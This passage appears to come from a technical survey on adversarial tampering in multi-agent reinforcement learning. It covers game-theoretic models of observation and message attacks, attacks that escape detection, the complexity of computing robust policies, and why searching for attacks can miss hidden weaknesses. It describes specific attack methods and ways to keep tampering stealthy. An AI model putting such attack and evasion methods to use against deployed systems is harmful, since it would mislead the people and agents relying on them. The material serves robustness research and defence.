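2. The tamperer sees whatever the modeller allows it to see, which may be $s'$, $o$, both or neither. It picks altered observations $\tilde{o}$ from a set $B(s', o)$ of permitted ones. The other agents submit dummy actions. The state becomes $s'$, and each agent $i$ receives $\tilde{o}_i$.

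The transition function of the new game is

$$\bar{T}(s, a, (s', o)) = T(s, a, s')\, O(o \mid s, a, s'), \qquad \bar{T}((s', o), \tilde{o}, s') = 1$$

Rewards arrive only in the first half of each step. The discount factor per half-step is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so a full step discounts by $\gamma$. The game begins with the first observations pending, so the tamperer can alter those too.

This is an ordinary POSG. The tamperer has its own actions, observations and reward, like any other agent, and its action is the altered observation. The survey's parameters become limits on that action. Magnitude and scope determine which observations belong to $B(s', o)$. For a random tempo, the state can include a randomly set marker for whether tampering is currently possible, and $B(s', o)$ contains only $o$ when it is not. If the tamperer can make only a fixed number of alterations, the state can record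 how many are left. Altered actions work the same way, with the chosen actions pending instead of the observations.

The survey's "no" for tampering in a POSG is therefore correct only if the modeller must keep the original agents and time steps. Otherwise, it is a matter of notation and convenience. Keeping the attack separate from the environment is convenient because researchers can run several attacks on one simulator and compare them. It also avoids the larger model that the extra player creates. With 100 states and two agents that each have ten possible observations, there are 100 joint observations, so the split game has 100 + 100 × 100 = 10,100 states.

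In return, the extra player can tamper in more ways than the survey's function $v_i$, which is defined to alter agent $i$'s observation using that observation alone. The player can look at what every agent is about to see, remember earlier steps and choose at random.

### What a false reading costs

In the two-door game without a sender, the receiver has only its sensor, which is right with probability 0.7. The adversary knows where the prize is, and in a random share $\beta$ of rounds it can choose the sensor's reading. The receiver cannot tell which rounds these are. If the adversary always makes the reading point to the wrong door, a receiver that follows the reading wins with probability $0.7(1-\beta)$.

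That is the best the receiver can do as long as the result stays above one half, which means as long as $\beta$ is below 2/7, or about 29%. With a larger $\beta$, readings would be wrong more often than right, and the receiver could profit by doing the opposite. The adversary then has to leave some readings correct, so that they are right exactly half the time. The receiver can always win half its games by picking the same door every time. The game value is therefore

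$$\max\bigl(0.5,\; 0.7(1-\beta)\bigr)$$

which is 0.63 at $\beta = 0.1$.

What the adversary knows affects the damage even if the share of altered rounds stays at 10%.

| Adversary | Game value at a 10% share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Overwrites readings in random rounds, knowing nothing | 0.68 |
| Inverts readings in random rounds, not knowing where the prize is | 0.66 |
| Shows the wrong door in random rounds | 0.63 |
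| Knows the prize and the reading, and picks its own rounds | 0.60 |

The adversary in the last row does more damage because it never wastes its interference on a reading that was already wrong. It is also the only one that needs the split time step, since it decides after seeing the reading. The others could choose their interference in advance, as an ordinary action that affects $O$. An owner who tests the receiver with random overwriting would measure a loss of 0.02, a fifth of what the best-informed adversary can cause.

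### An attacker between the victim and its world

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar game for a single victim. It divides each time step at the four points where information passes between the victim and its environment: the state, the observation, the action and the reward. At each point, an attacker may replace the value with another from a permitted set.

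If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an MDP. Its state records what has happened so far within the current step, so the attacker doesn't need to remember earlier steps. This extends Zhang and colleagues' 2020 model, in which the attacker could falsify only the state the victim sees. If the rewards take finitely many values, the MDP's size is polynomial in the sizes of the original problem and the victim's policy, and the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. The attacker needs to see everything that passes between the victim and the environment.

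To study defence, McMahan and colleagues give the victim its own move after it receives the altered observation. The players take turns, and the attacker sees the whole state while the victim sees only the altered observation. The victim commits to a policy first and the attacker responds, as in the Stackelberg games described earlier.

Finding a good defence in this game is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This holds even if an approximate answer is enough and both sides ignore their histories. The difficulty comes from the victim's unreliable observations, not from the attacker's ability to adapt. Even when the attack is fixed and known, planning from those observations amounts to solving a POMDP.

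The problem becomes tractable if the victim sees the full state and the attacker cannot falsify those observations, even if it can alter the victim's actions. In a game with a fixed number of steps, the victim can then plan backwards from the end. The attacker sees which action the victim has chosen before altering it, so randomising does not help the victim. The victim can evaluate each action against the attacker's best reply and choose the best one. This works whatever the attacker's aims are. For games without a fixed end, McMahan and colleagues prove a similar result when the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

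Trustworthy sensors can therefore make it much easier for a defender to compute a robust policy, even if the motors can still be attacked, but they do not necessarily prevent the worst damage. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, the victim earned 1 point for every step at its goal and lost 20 whenever it entered lava. It scored 3 without an attack, −100 when the attacker falsified its observations, and −160 when the attacker altered its actions.

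The attacker could act only in two parts of the grid. A policy that avoided both still scored 3, because a safe route of the same length happened to exist. In other environments, the safe route may well be longer.

McMahan and colleagues say their results also hold for several victims, because the victims' joint action can be treated as one large action. They acknowledge that the victims may then have to correlate their choices. Team members who see different things and cannot communicate may be unable to do this, so the tractable cases do not automatically extend to teams in a general POSG.

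### Teams that see different false states

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) models a team of agents that share one reward, each with its own adversary. The adversary knows the true state and shows its agent a false one from a permitted set. The agent acts only on the false state it is currently shown, without memory.

For games with finitely many states and actions, they prove that every team policy has a worst set of adversaries. However, some games have no team policy that is best from every starting state, and some have no equilibrium that holds from every starting state. There is always a policy with the best worst-case average over the starting states, which they call a *robust agent policy*.

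One of their examples has two agents, two actions and two states. In the first state, the agents earn 1 if their actions match. In the second, they earn 1 if their actions differ. The game switches states when the actions match and stays put when they differ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a team that sees the true state can earn 100 from either start. The table lists what three policies earn if the adversaries can show the agents either state.

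| Team policy | Start in first state | Start in second state |
|---|---|---|
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Each agent tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |

The agents can earn 100 from the second state only if they choose different actions whatever they see, but doing so earns nothing from the first. Which policy is best depends on how likely the game is to start in each state. If it starts in the second state 90% of the time, always choosing different actions earns 90 on average, while the other two policies earn about 50.

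The ban on memory matters here too. If the agents know that the game starts in the first state, they can match once, which takes them to the second state, and differ from then on. They earn the full 100 this way without looking at anything the adversaries show them. A team without memory cannot follow this plan.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same authors, is more hopeful. It defines a *robust equilibrium*, in which no agent or adversary can gain, starting from any state, by changing only its own policy, and states that one exists under five assumptions. The two most restrictive are that all agents share a reward and that, in any given state, different actions by the adversary produce different false states.

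As written, these assumptions do not seem to be enough, because the single-agent door problem satisfies them but has no equilibrium that holds for each door separately. If the adversary ever shows the same picture for both doors, no response to that picture is best for both. If it always shows different pictures, the agent's best response works out the door from the picture and wins every time, so the adversary would gain by changing one of the pictures. Han and colleagues say that an equilibrium can fail to exist because of this kind of conflict between states.

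The conflict disappears if the players judge policies by their expected return averaged over the starting states, as in a POSG. Under the conditions given earlier for POSGs in general, the game with an extra tamperer then has an equilibrium. The negative results show that agents cannot always be expected to have policies that are best from every state when they cannot tell which state they are in. These results are not a reason to avoid using a POSG, since it does not require such policies.

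He and colleagues also argue that methods for POSGs cannot handle false states, because a POSG does not account for the worst case and none of its agents observes the true state. But the definition of a POSG allows an agent to observe the full state and to have a reward that is the negative of another agent's.

Han and colleagues trained agents and adversaries together in simple simulated worlds. In *cooperative navigation*, three agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The table compares their method, RMA3C, with three standard ones. Scores are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

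| Method | No false states | Random errors | Trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |
| RMA3C | – | −390 | −401 |

RMA3C scored almost as well against trained adversaries as the other methods did without adversaries. But these adversaries came from RMA3C's own training, so its agents had practised against them. A stricter test would train new adversaries against the finished agents, as Littman did.

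### How little an attacker needs to see

Attackers who tamper with observations often use the victim's weights, or train a copy of its policy on its observations and actions. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) ask whether an attack can succeed with less access.

Their *Misalign* attack reads the agents' observations but not their actions. Teammates see related parts of the same world, so a neural network can learn to predict one agent's observation from the others'. The attack makes small changes to the observations to increase this network's prediction error, which is meant to make the agents' views of the world inconsistent. In a StarCraft battle, for example, agents will not attack together if each identifies a different enemy as the weakest.

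Their *Hadamard* attack adds a pattern to each agent's observation without reading anything, and the patterns are at right angles to one another. For two agents that each see two numbers, the patterns could be $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change. This is again meant to push the agents' perceptions in unrelated directions, but it is only a heuristic because the attacker does not know what the numbers mean.

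Andam and colleagues tested the attacks on 22 tasks that involved gathering food, moving warehouse shelves and fighting StarCraft battles. In several tasks, Misalign did at least as much damage as an attack that imitated the victims' policies, although it used less information. Preparing it could take observations from as few as 1,000 time steps. Keeping a team's weights and actions secret is therefore not a sufficient defence. However, both attacks assume that the adversary can already change what the agents see, and the paper does not specify how it would gain that access.

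In the game with an extra player, the two attacks differ in what the tamperer observes, which is the whole team's pending observations for Misalign and a blank for Hadamard. The survey's $v_i$ cannot represent Misalign as defined, because the change to one agent's observation depends on what the others are about to see.

### Which message, which victim, when

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues instead assume an attacker with full knowledge of the victims' networks, to measure the worst case. Their attack estimates how strongly each message affects the victim's choice of action, and uses these estimates to choose which victim, messages and time steps to attack.

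The thirty scenarios combine five tasks, two ways of communicating and three attack rates, with the attacker altering messages in roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of steps. In the half of the scenarios where the new attacks did best, they improved on earlier ones by an average of 42%. The overall results are mixed, as in the largest task, where up to 20 vehicles cross four junctions. Lower rewards mean the attack did more damage.

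| Communication | Share of steps attacked | Reward under the best new attack | Reward under the best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share full observations (−28.2 without an attack) | 25% | −169.8 | −110.5 |
| | 50% | −218.4 | −188.7 |
| | 75% | −190.4 | −261.1 |
| Agents choose from a few learned messages (−25.8 without an attack) | 25% | −25.0 | −28.6 |
| | 50% | −25.3 | −30.1 |
| | 75% | −27.1 | −32.8 |

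How the agents communicated mattered far more than the choice of attack. Agents that shared everything they saw came to depend heavily on their messages, and the attacks caused up to 22 collisions per episode, compared with 0.14 normally. The attacks had little effect on agents with a few learned messages.

An attack can also change an agent's action without doing much harm. In the first version of this task, one earlier method changed the victim's action at every step it attacked, but the average number of collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. The method presumably attacked when stopping and going were about equally good.

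Timing probably explains another result from the same task. When the new method tried only to make the victim change its action in about a quarter of steps, the reward fell to −31. When it gave more weight to harmful changes, the reward fell to −170. These vehicles can only stop or go, so both versions push the victim towards the same alternative action, but they select different victims and moments.

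In a navigation task, five of the eight attacks raised the victims' reward from 1.56 to about 2 when they altered a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues had assumed that victims are well trained, so forcing them to change an action could never improve the result. Evidently these agents were not that well trained, and changing their actions sometimes helped. A small drop in reward under attack may therefore reflect a mediocre policy rather than a robust one.

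### Tampering that goes unnoticed

The basic tuple does not require the adversary to be stealthy. A modeller who wants stealth can restrict the permitted set $B$ or lower the adversary's reward when somebody notices the attack. McMahan and colleagues restrict the set, for instance to false images that look like the true one. Standen and colleagues treat a message attack as harder to detect if it makes smaller changes, occurs at fewer steps and alters fewer messages. But altering fewer messages can make the attack fail, since the voting defence of Sun and colleagues, described earlier, works only against a limited number of altered messages.

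An adversary can do more harm in the long run by attacking less often. Suppose the receiver in the two-door game without a sender finds out after each round where the prize was, and knows that its sensor should be right 70% of the time. Tampering in 10% of rounds lowers this to 63%, and the gap takes about 170 rounds to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion. By then the receiver has lost about 12 wins. If the adversary tampers in only 1% of rounds, reaching the threshold takes about 17,000 rounds, and the receiver loses about 120 wins before it has reason to suspect anything.

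If the receiver could tell which rounds were open to tampering, it would recover only part of the drop in its win rate. It would guess in those rounds and follow its sensor in the rest. With 10% of rounds open to tampering, it would win 68% of the time instead of 63%, which is still below the original 70% because it has no usable reading in the affected rounds.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether a victim could notice it, because observations also have to make sense in order. A warehouse robot that moves one cell per step should not suddenly see the far end of the building, even though that view is perfectly normal in itself. To require plausible sequences, a modeller can permit a false observation $\tilde{o}_i^t$ only if the victim could have received it without any tampering, given its history so far:

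$$P(\tilde{o}_i^t \mid h_i^{t-1}, a_i^{t-1}) > 0$$

Here $h_i^{t-1}$ includes the false observations the victim has already received. The tamperer has to keep new observations consistent with those, so the game's state must record enough of what it has shown before. The tamperer could still mislead the robot about where it is, but only by shifting what the robot observes a little at a time.

How much this rule protects the victim depends on how noisy its observations are. It gives the receiver in the two-door game no protection, because a sensor that is wrong 30% of the time can produce any sequence of readings. With a perfect sensor and a prize that does not move, a single change in the reading would prove tampering.

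Some small changes are easy to detect. The learned messages in *Finding the Weakest Link* were pairs of numbers such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are a distance of 2 apart. The attack could move a message by at most 1, so it usually produced a pair that no honest agent would send. A receiver could undo the change by rounding each message to the nearest valid one, except when the altered message is exactly halfway between two.

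Misalign may be noticeable in a different way, because its changes are individually small but together are designed to make the agents' observations disagree. A defender who can collect those observations could train the same kind of predictor as the attacker and watch for a rise in its error. Agents that act only on their own histories cannot compare observations unless they exchange messages, which the adversary may also be able to alter.

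## The cost of computing a robust policy

Once an attack is described as a POSG, the victim's owner still has to find a policy that does well whatever the adversary does. The number of policies to choose from grows extremely quickly with the length of the game.

### Counting policies

A deterministic policy must name an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. The agent's own past actions add nothing to the count, because the policy and the observations already determine them. In the version of the game that Hansen and colleagues use, the agent picks its first action before it has seen anything. With $|A|$ actions, $|\Omega|$ observations (at least two) and $T$ steps, the number of deterministic policies is

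$$|A|^{\,1 + |\Omega| + \dots + |\Omega|^{T-1}} = |A|^{\frac{|\Omega|^T - 1}{|\Omega| - 1}}$$

The table gives the numbers for two actions and two observations.

| Steps | Choices a policy must specify | Policies for one agent | Pairs of policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

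A receiver in a single round of the two-door game has 16 deterministic policies. If it plays two rounds and learns after the first where the prize was, it has about 69 billion. None of them guarantees a better result against a hostile sender than using the sensor in both rounds.

A problem can have a large number of policies and still be easy to solve. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has about 10³⁰ policies that depend only on the current state, yet a computer can find the best one quickly by working out the best action for each state separately. In a POSG, the best action after one history depends on what the other agents do after their own histories, so the actions cannot be worked out separately.

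### What complexity theory rules out

MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that Dec-POMDPs cannot. They asked whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least $K$. With two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, this question is NEXP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

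This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without the unproven assumptions that such results often need. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, whereas exact algorithms for finite-horizon POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. For a problem of size 5, $2^5$ is 32, while $2^{2^5}$ is about 4.3 billion.

The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a large grid can be filled with given types of square tile, under rules about which types may sit next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a game for two agents. Each agent learns one position on the grid, bit by bit, and then names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position or incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions. Neither knows the other's position, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both have memorised the same correct tiling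 of the whole grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the agents learn their positions in only 40 steps, but a policy has to specify about a million tiles. A planner that saw both positions would only need to choose two tiles that avoid the penalty.

Better sensors do not necessarily make the problem easier. With three or more agents, it remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations would reveal the exact state, because no agent sees all of them. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the same kind of problem becomes much easier, though still NP-complete, if each agent's movements and observations are independent of the others'. But that condition excludes most of the attacks in the previous sections, because an adversary that cannot affect the victim's state or observations cannot mislead it with a message or block its sensor.

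Competition makes the general problem even harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* considers two teams of equal size and asks whether one has policies that earn each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the other team does. The policies are deterministic, and the game lasts as many steps as there are bits in its description. With at least two agents per team, the problem is complete for NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$, which is NEXP with instant answers to problems in NP. The added difficulty comes from having to check a team's guessed policies against every possible reply. An owner who buys a team policy sold as robust therefore cannot count on a quick way to verify it.

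The result does not cover randomised policies, which a player needs in games such as matching pennies. When one agent faces one opponent in a zero-sum game and both may randomise, a linear program can find the exact solution in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, although the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. As far as anyone knows, then, defending a team whose members cannot pool their information is harder than defending a single agent.

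Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy earns at least a given amount. Bernstein and colleagues credit this result to Madani and colleagues (1999). Every POMDP is also a POSG, so the problem is undecidable for POSGs too. With discounting, however, one can cut the game off and bound the error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first 459 steps is worth less than 1% of the largest possible total. An owner can therefore still ask for an approximate guarantee, but only by solving a game hundreds of steps long.

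Approximate solutions are also hard to compute in general. Chang and colleagues cite a proof that finding a nearly optimal solution is NP-hard, and McMahan and colleagues' hardness result for defending against tampered observations also covers approximate answers. These results concern the hardest games of a given size, so a particular game may be much easier. Someone who wants a guarantee has to keep the game small or find structure in it that an algorithm can use.

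### Building policies from the last step

Hansen and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing every policy by discarding bad ones early. It represents a policy as a tree, with an action at the root and a branch for each observation that might follow. It starts with trees for the last step, which are single actions, and then repeats three operations:

1. For each agent, build every tree that begins with one action and continues, after each observation, with one of the trees kept from the previous round. If the agent kept $q$ trees, this gives $|A|\,q^{|\Omega|}$ new ones.
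2. Calculate the expected reward of each new tree for every combination of a state and the other agents' trees.
3. Discard a tree if, for every belief about the state and the other agents' trees, some remaining tree does at least as well. Repeat for all agents until nothing more can go, since discarding one agent's trees can make another agent's trees redundant.

Suppose the receiver in the two-door game has only its sensor. It can follow the reading, do the opposite, always open L or always open R. The algorithm discards doing the opposite, because it wins with probability 0.3 wherever the prize is, while following the reading wins with probability 0.7. It keeps "always open L" and "always open R" because each is the best choice if the prize is probably behind that door. With two actions and two observations, the algorithm builds 2 × 3² = 18 trees in the next round instead of 2 × 4² = 32.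 The reduction grows with every round, because discarded trees are never used to build larger ones.

Hansen and colleagues tested the algorithm on two radio nodes that share a channel. The nodes earn a point for each message that gets through, but messages collide if both nodes transmit at once. The problem has five states, and each node has two actions and two observations. With 2 gigabytes of memory, a brute-force version that discarded nothing completed three steps before running out. The new algorithm completed four, keeping about 1% of the trees that brute force would have produced. When both nodes start with a message to send, the best pair of four-step policies earns 3.89 out of a possible 4.

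Discarding 99% of the trees therefore allowed one extra step. The remaining 1% of 32,768 is about 330 trees per agent, from which the algorithm would build over 200,000 in the fifth round. It would then have to evaluate each of them against every one of the other agent's trees in every state, producing more than 200 billion numbers.

### Searching over occupancy states

For two-player zero-sum games, Delage and colleagues instead use an offline planner that considers both players' policies at once. An agent cannot compute a belief about the state without the other player's policy. The planner tracks an *occupancy state*, the probability of each pair of histories the two players might have, given the policies they have used so far.

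The middle column shows the occupancy state just before the receiver chooses when the sender always tells the truth. The last column shows it when the sender always sends L.

| Sender saw | Receiver got (message, reading) | Truthful sender | Sender always sends L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L, L | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| L | L, R | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| R | L, L | 0 | 0.15 |
| R | L, R | 0 | 0.35 |
| R | R, L | 0.15 | 0 |
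| R | R, R | 0.35 | 0 |

If the message is L and the reading is R, the prize is certainly behind L in the first case and has a 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% chance of being there in the second. The occupancy state thus supplies what the receiver's own history lacks. No player ever observes it, but the planner can use it to break the game into steps:

$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\beta^1} \min_{\beta^2} \bigl[\, r(\sigma, \beta^1, \beta^2) + \gamma\, V_{t+1}(\sigma') \,\bigr]$$

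Here $\sigma$ is the occupancy state and $\sigma'$ is the next one. Each $\beta^i$ is player $i$'s rule for the current step, which gives a probability for each action after each possible history. $V_t$ is the value of the rest of the game.

There are infinitely many occupancy states, so the algorithm cannot calculate $V_t$ for each one and instead keeps an upper and a lower bound on it. Delage and colleagues prove that similar occupancy states have similar values, so tightening the bounds at one state also tightens them at nearby states. The search, a version of *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), starts at the beginning of the game and assumes that each player acts on the bound that is more optimistic for that player. It follows the resulting occupancy states forward until the bounds are close enough, then works backwards and tightens them. It repeats this until the bounds at the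 start differ by no more than a chosen $\epsilon$. It can then extract a policy for each player that is within $\epsilon$ of optimal in the worst case.

Delage and colleagues prove that the search finishes in finite time. Their proof covers the space of occupancy states with small regions, but the number of regions can be extremely large. Their five test games had two to four states, two to four actions per player and at most three observations. The table compares HSVI with a linear program and with CFR+, which repeatedly goes through the game tree and shifts each player towards actions that would have earned more. A time means the method reached its target within an hour, and a percentage is the remaining gap between what the two players can guarantee, relative to the widest possible gap.

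| Game | Steps | HSVI | Linear program | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 4 minutes | 1 second | 13 minutes |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 4.9% | 13 seconds | 1.5% |
| Recycling Robot | 5 | 10.7% | No result | No result |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 minutes | No result |
| Competitive Tiger | 5 | 53.3% | No result | No result |

The linear program was faster whenever it finished. HSVI's advantage is that it gives valid bounds even when it runs out of time, though a gap of 53% is too wide to be very informative about the game.

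The same approach covers a POMDP whose exact probabilities the agent does not know. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) treats the uncertainty as an opponent, as in the robust MDPs discussed earlier, and turns the problem into a zero-sum game over occupancy states. Computing a robust policy therefore still requires solving a game when the agent faces an uncertain model instead of an adversary.

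### Longer games

Newer methods reach longer horizons but offer weaker guarantees. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, calculate values only at a sample of points and bound how far the resulting policy's worst case can fall short of the game value. If $m$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\delta$ is the greatest distance from any reachable point to the nearest sampled one, then for a game of $n$ steps with a discount factor close to 1 their bound is approximately

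$$2\,m\,\delta\,n(n+1)$$

For ten steps and rewards of at most 1, this is $220\,\delta$. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 therefore requires every reachable point to lie within about 0.0005 of a sampled one, where the greatest possible distance is 2. To save time, some versions of the algorithm also discard points and calculations that seem redundant. Escudie and colleagues warn that discarding both can invalidate the guarantee.

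Their algorithm produced policies for games of up to ten steps within two hours, but they could not compute the exploitability of the ten-step policies within their budget. In a four-step pursuit game, two versions of the algorithm both estimated the game's value as 0, but one version's policy had an exploitability of 6 and the other's had an exploitability of 95. An owner who looked only at the estimated values could not have told which policy was less exploitable.

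*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) presents a method that handles games of up to 100 steps. It keeps one current policy for each player. At every step, a linear program finds an improvement for each player against an opponent that tries to minimise that player's reward. The algorithm blends the improvement into the current policy instead of replacing the policy, and adds a little random exploration to keep covering situations the current policies avoid. This approach concentrates the computation on the parts of the game that the two policies reach.

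In a 100-step version of Mabc, a zero-sum adaptation of the radio problem, the method reached an exploitability of 0.03 in about a fifth of the time CFR+ took to reach 0.2. In the 100-step Recycling Robot game, its exploitability was 0.68 and the value was about 4.9, so the policies were not close to equilibrium. The earlier point-based method did better on ten-step Adversarial Tiger, where broad coverage of the game matters more.

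These games are very long but also very small, with only four states in the two 100-step examples. The proof that the method converges assumes exact calculations at each step and enough exploration, and it doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Escudie and colleagues also approximate exploitability, so the figure of 0.03 is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

### When learning needs few episodes

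All these methods start from a complete description of the game. A learner without one must also discover the rules by playing, and the number of episodes it needs depends on what its observations reveal.

Suppose an agent must make 20 choices between two options and earns a reward only if all 20 are right. If it learns nothing until the end, it can only try sequences one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. If a light shows after each choice whether all choices so far are correct, each failure identifies one more correct choice, and the agent fails at most 20 times. Even if the light is right just 70% of the time, about 90 readings per choice reduce the chance of misjudging that choice to below one in a thousand, so 1,800 episodes suffice for all 20. If the light is right only 51% of the time, each choice may need about 35,000 readings.

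Learning theorists express this condition with a matrix that gives the probability of each observation in each state. For the sensor in the two-door game, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

A game is *weakly revealing* if different probability distributions over the states always lead to different distributions over the observations. The smallest singular value of the matrix measures how much the observation distributions differ. It is 0.4 here, 0.02 for a sensor that is right 51% of the time, and zero for one that is right half the time. With few agents, some algorithms learn an approximate equilibrium of a weakly revealing game in a number of episodes polynomial in the game's size and in the inverse of this value. The bound doesn't cover computation between episodes, when the algorithm may still have to solve planning problems as hard as those above.

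The same caution applies to Arora's 2026 guarantee for learning against an opponent that adapts. Total policy regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so cutting the average regret to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes, however much computation each one requires.

Sharing information reduces the computation. If team members immediately share everything they see, they can act as one agent, and the Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP. Sharing with a delay also helps. Without sharing, if there are two actions and two observations, an agent about to take its tenth action could have seen any of 512 observation sequences, so there are $2^{512}$ deterministic rules for that one choice. If everyone learns the others' observations and actions one step late, only the latest observation is private, and there are four rules for each shared history. Hansen and colleagues mention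 an algorithm from 1982 for this case.

An adversary will not share its observations, so these reductions in computation apply only to the defenders' side of the game. The defenders also depend on their shared channel, which the adversary may be able to attack.

### Training against learned attackers

Deep reinforcement learning does not compute exact solutions. Developers typically train the victim and an adversary in turn, as in the nine-round Go experiment, where new adversaries could still beat the final victim.

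Let $W(\pi)$ be the lowest expected return to which any adversary can hold the victim's policy $\pi$. If a search finds an adversary $\hat{\sigma}$, then

$$W(\pi) \le J(\pi, \hat{\sigma})$$

where $J(\pi, \hat{\sigma})$ is the victim's return against it. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad. An unsuccessful one leaves $W(\pi)$ anywhere between the lowest possible return and the return the victim just achieved.

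A search for attacks can miss a severe weakness. Suppose a receiver uses its sensor until the sender has sent one particular sequence of 30 messages, and from then on believes whatever the sender says. An adversary that tries sequences at random has less than one chance in a billion of finding it on each attempt. A million attempts have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, and near misses earn no reward that could guide the search. An adversary that knew the sequence could make the receiver lose every subsequent game.

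Playing more games against the same adversary does not solve this. If the adversary loses 1,000 games in a row, one can be 95% confident that it wins less than 0.3% of the time, but this does not limit how often other adversaries might win. The repaired KataGo had such a record against Wang and colleagues' first adversary before they found the ring attack.

To narrow the gap, an owner needs a lower bound on $W(\pi)$ as well as an upper one. One way to get it is to assume the adversary has more information than it really would, which cannot make it less dangerous. If the adversary sees everything, finding the best attack on a fixed policy becomes an MDP, which is much easier to solve than a POMDP. In the earlier example, the hostile sender sees the correct door only 60% of the time. An owner who had found the best attack and solved the easier problem would know that the receiver's worst case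 lies between 0, its return against an all-seeing sender, and 0.4, its return against the attack found. Message certificates such as Sun and colleagues' vote also limit what an attack can do and require no search, but they restrict the victim's action, not its loss.

For a large neural network, even the easier problem may be infeasible to solve, because the state must include the network's memory. The owner can still solve a scaled-down version of the game exactly and check how much of the worst-case loss the usual search finds. The owner can also test the search at full size by planting a known weakness in a copy of the full policy. If the search misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the policy has none.

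It also helps to plot the adversary's success rate against the computation spent on training it. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the measured robustness partly reflects the budget. KataGo's defence against the ring attack, for instance, looked complete until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further. A flat curve is better evidence of robustness, especially if adversaries with different starting points and training methods level off at the same success rate, but they could all be missing the same weakness.
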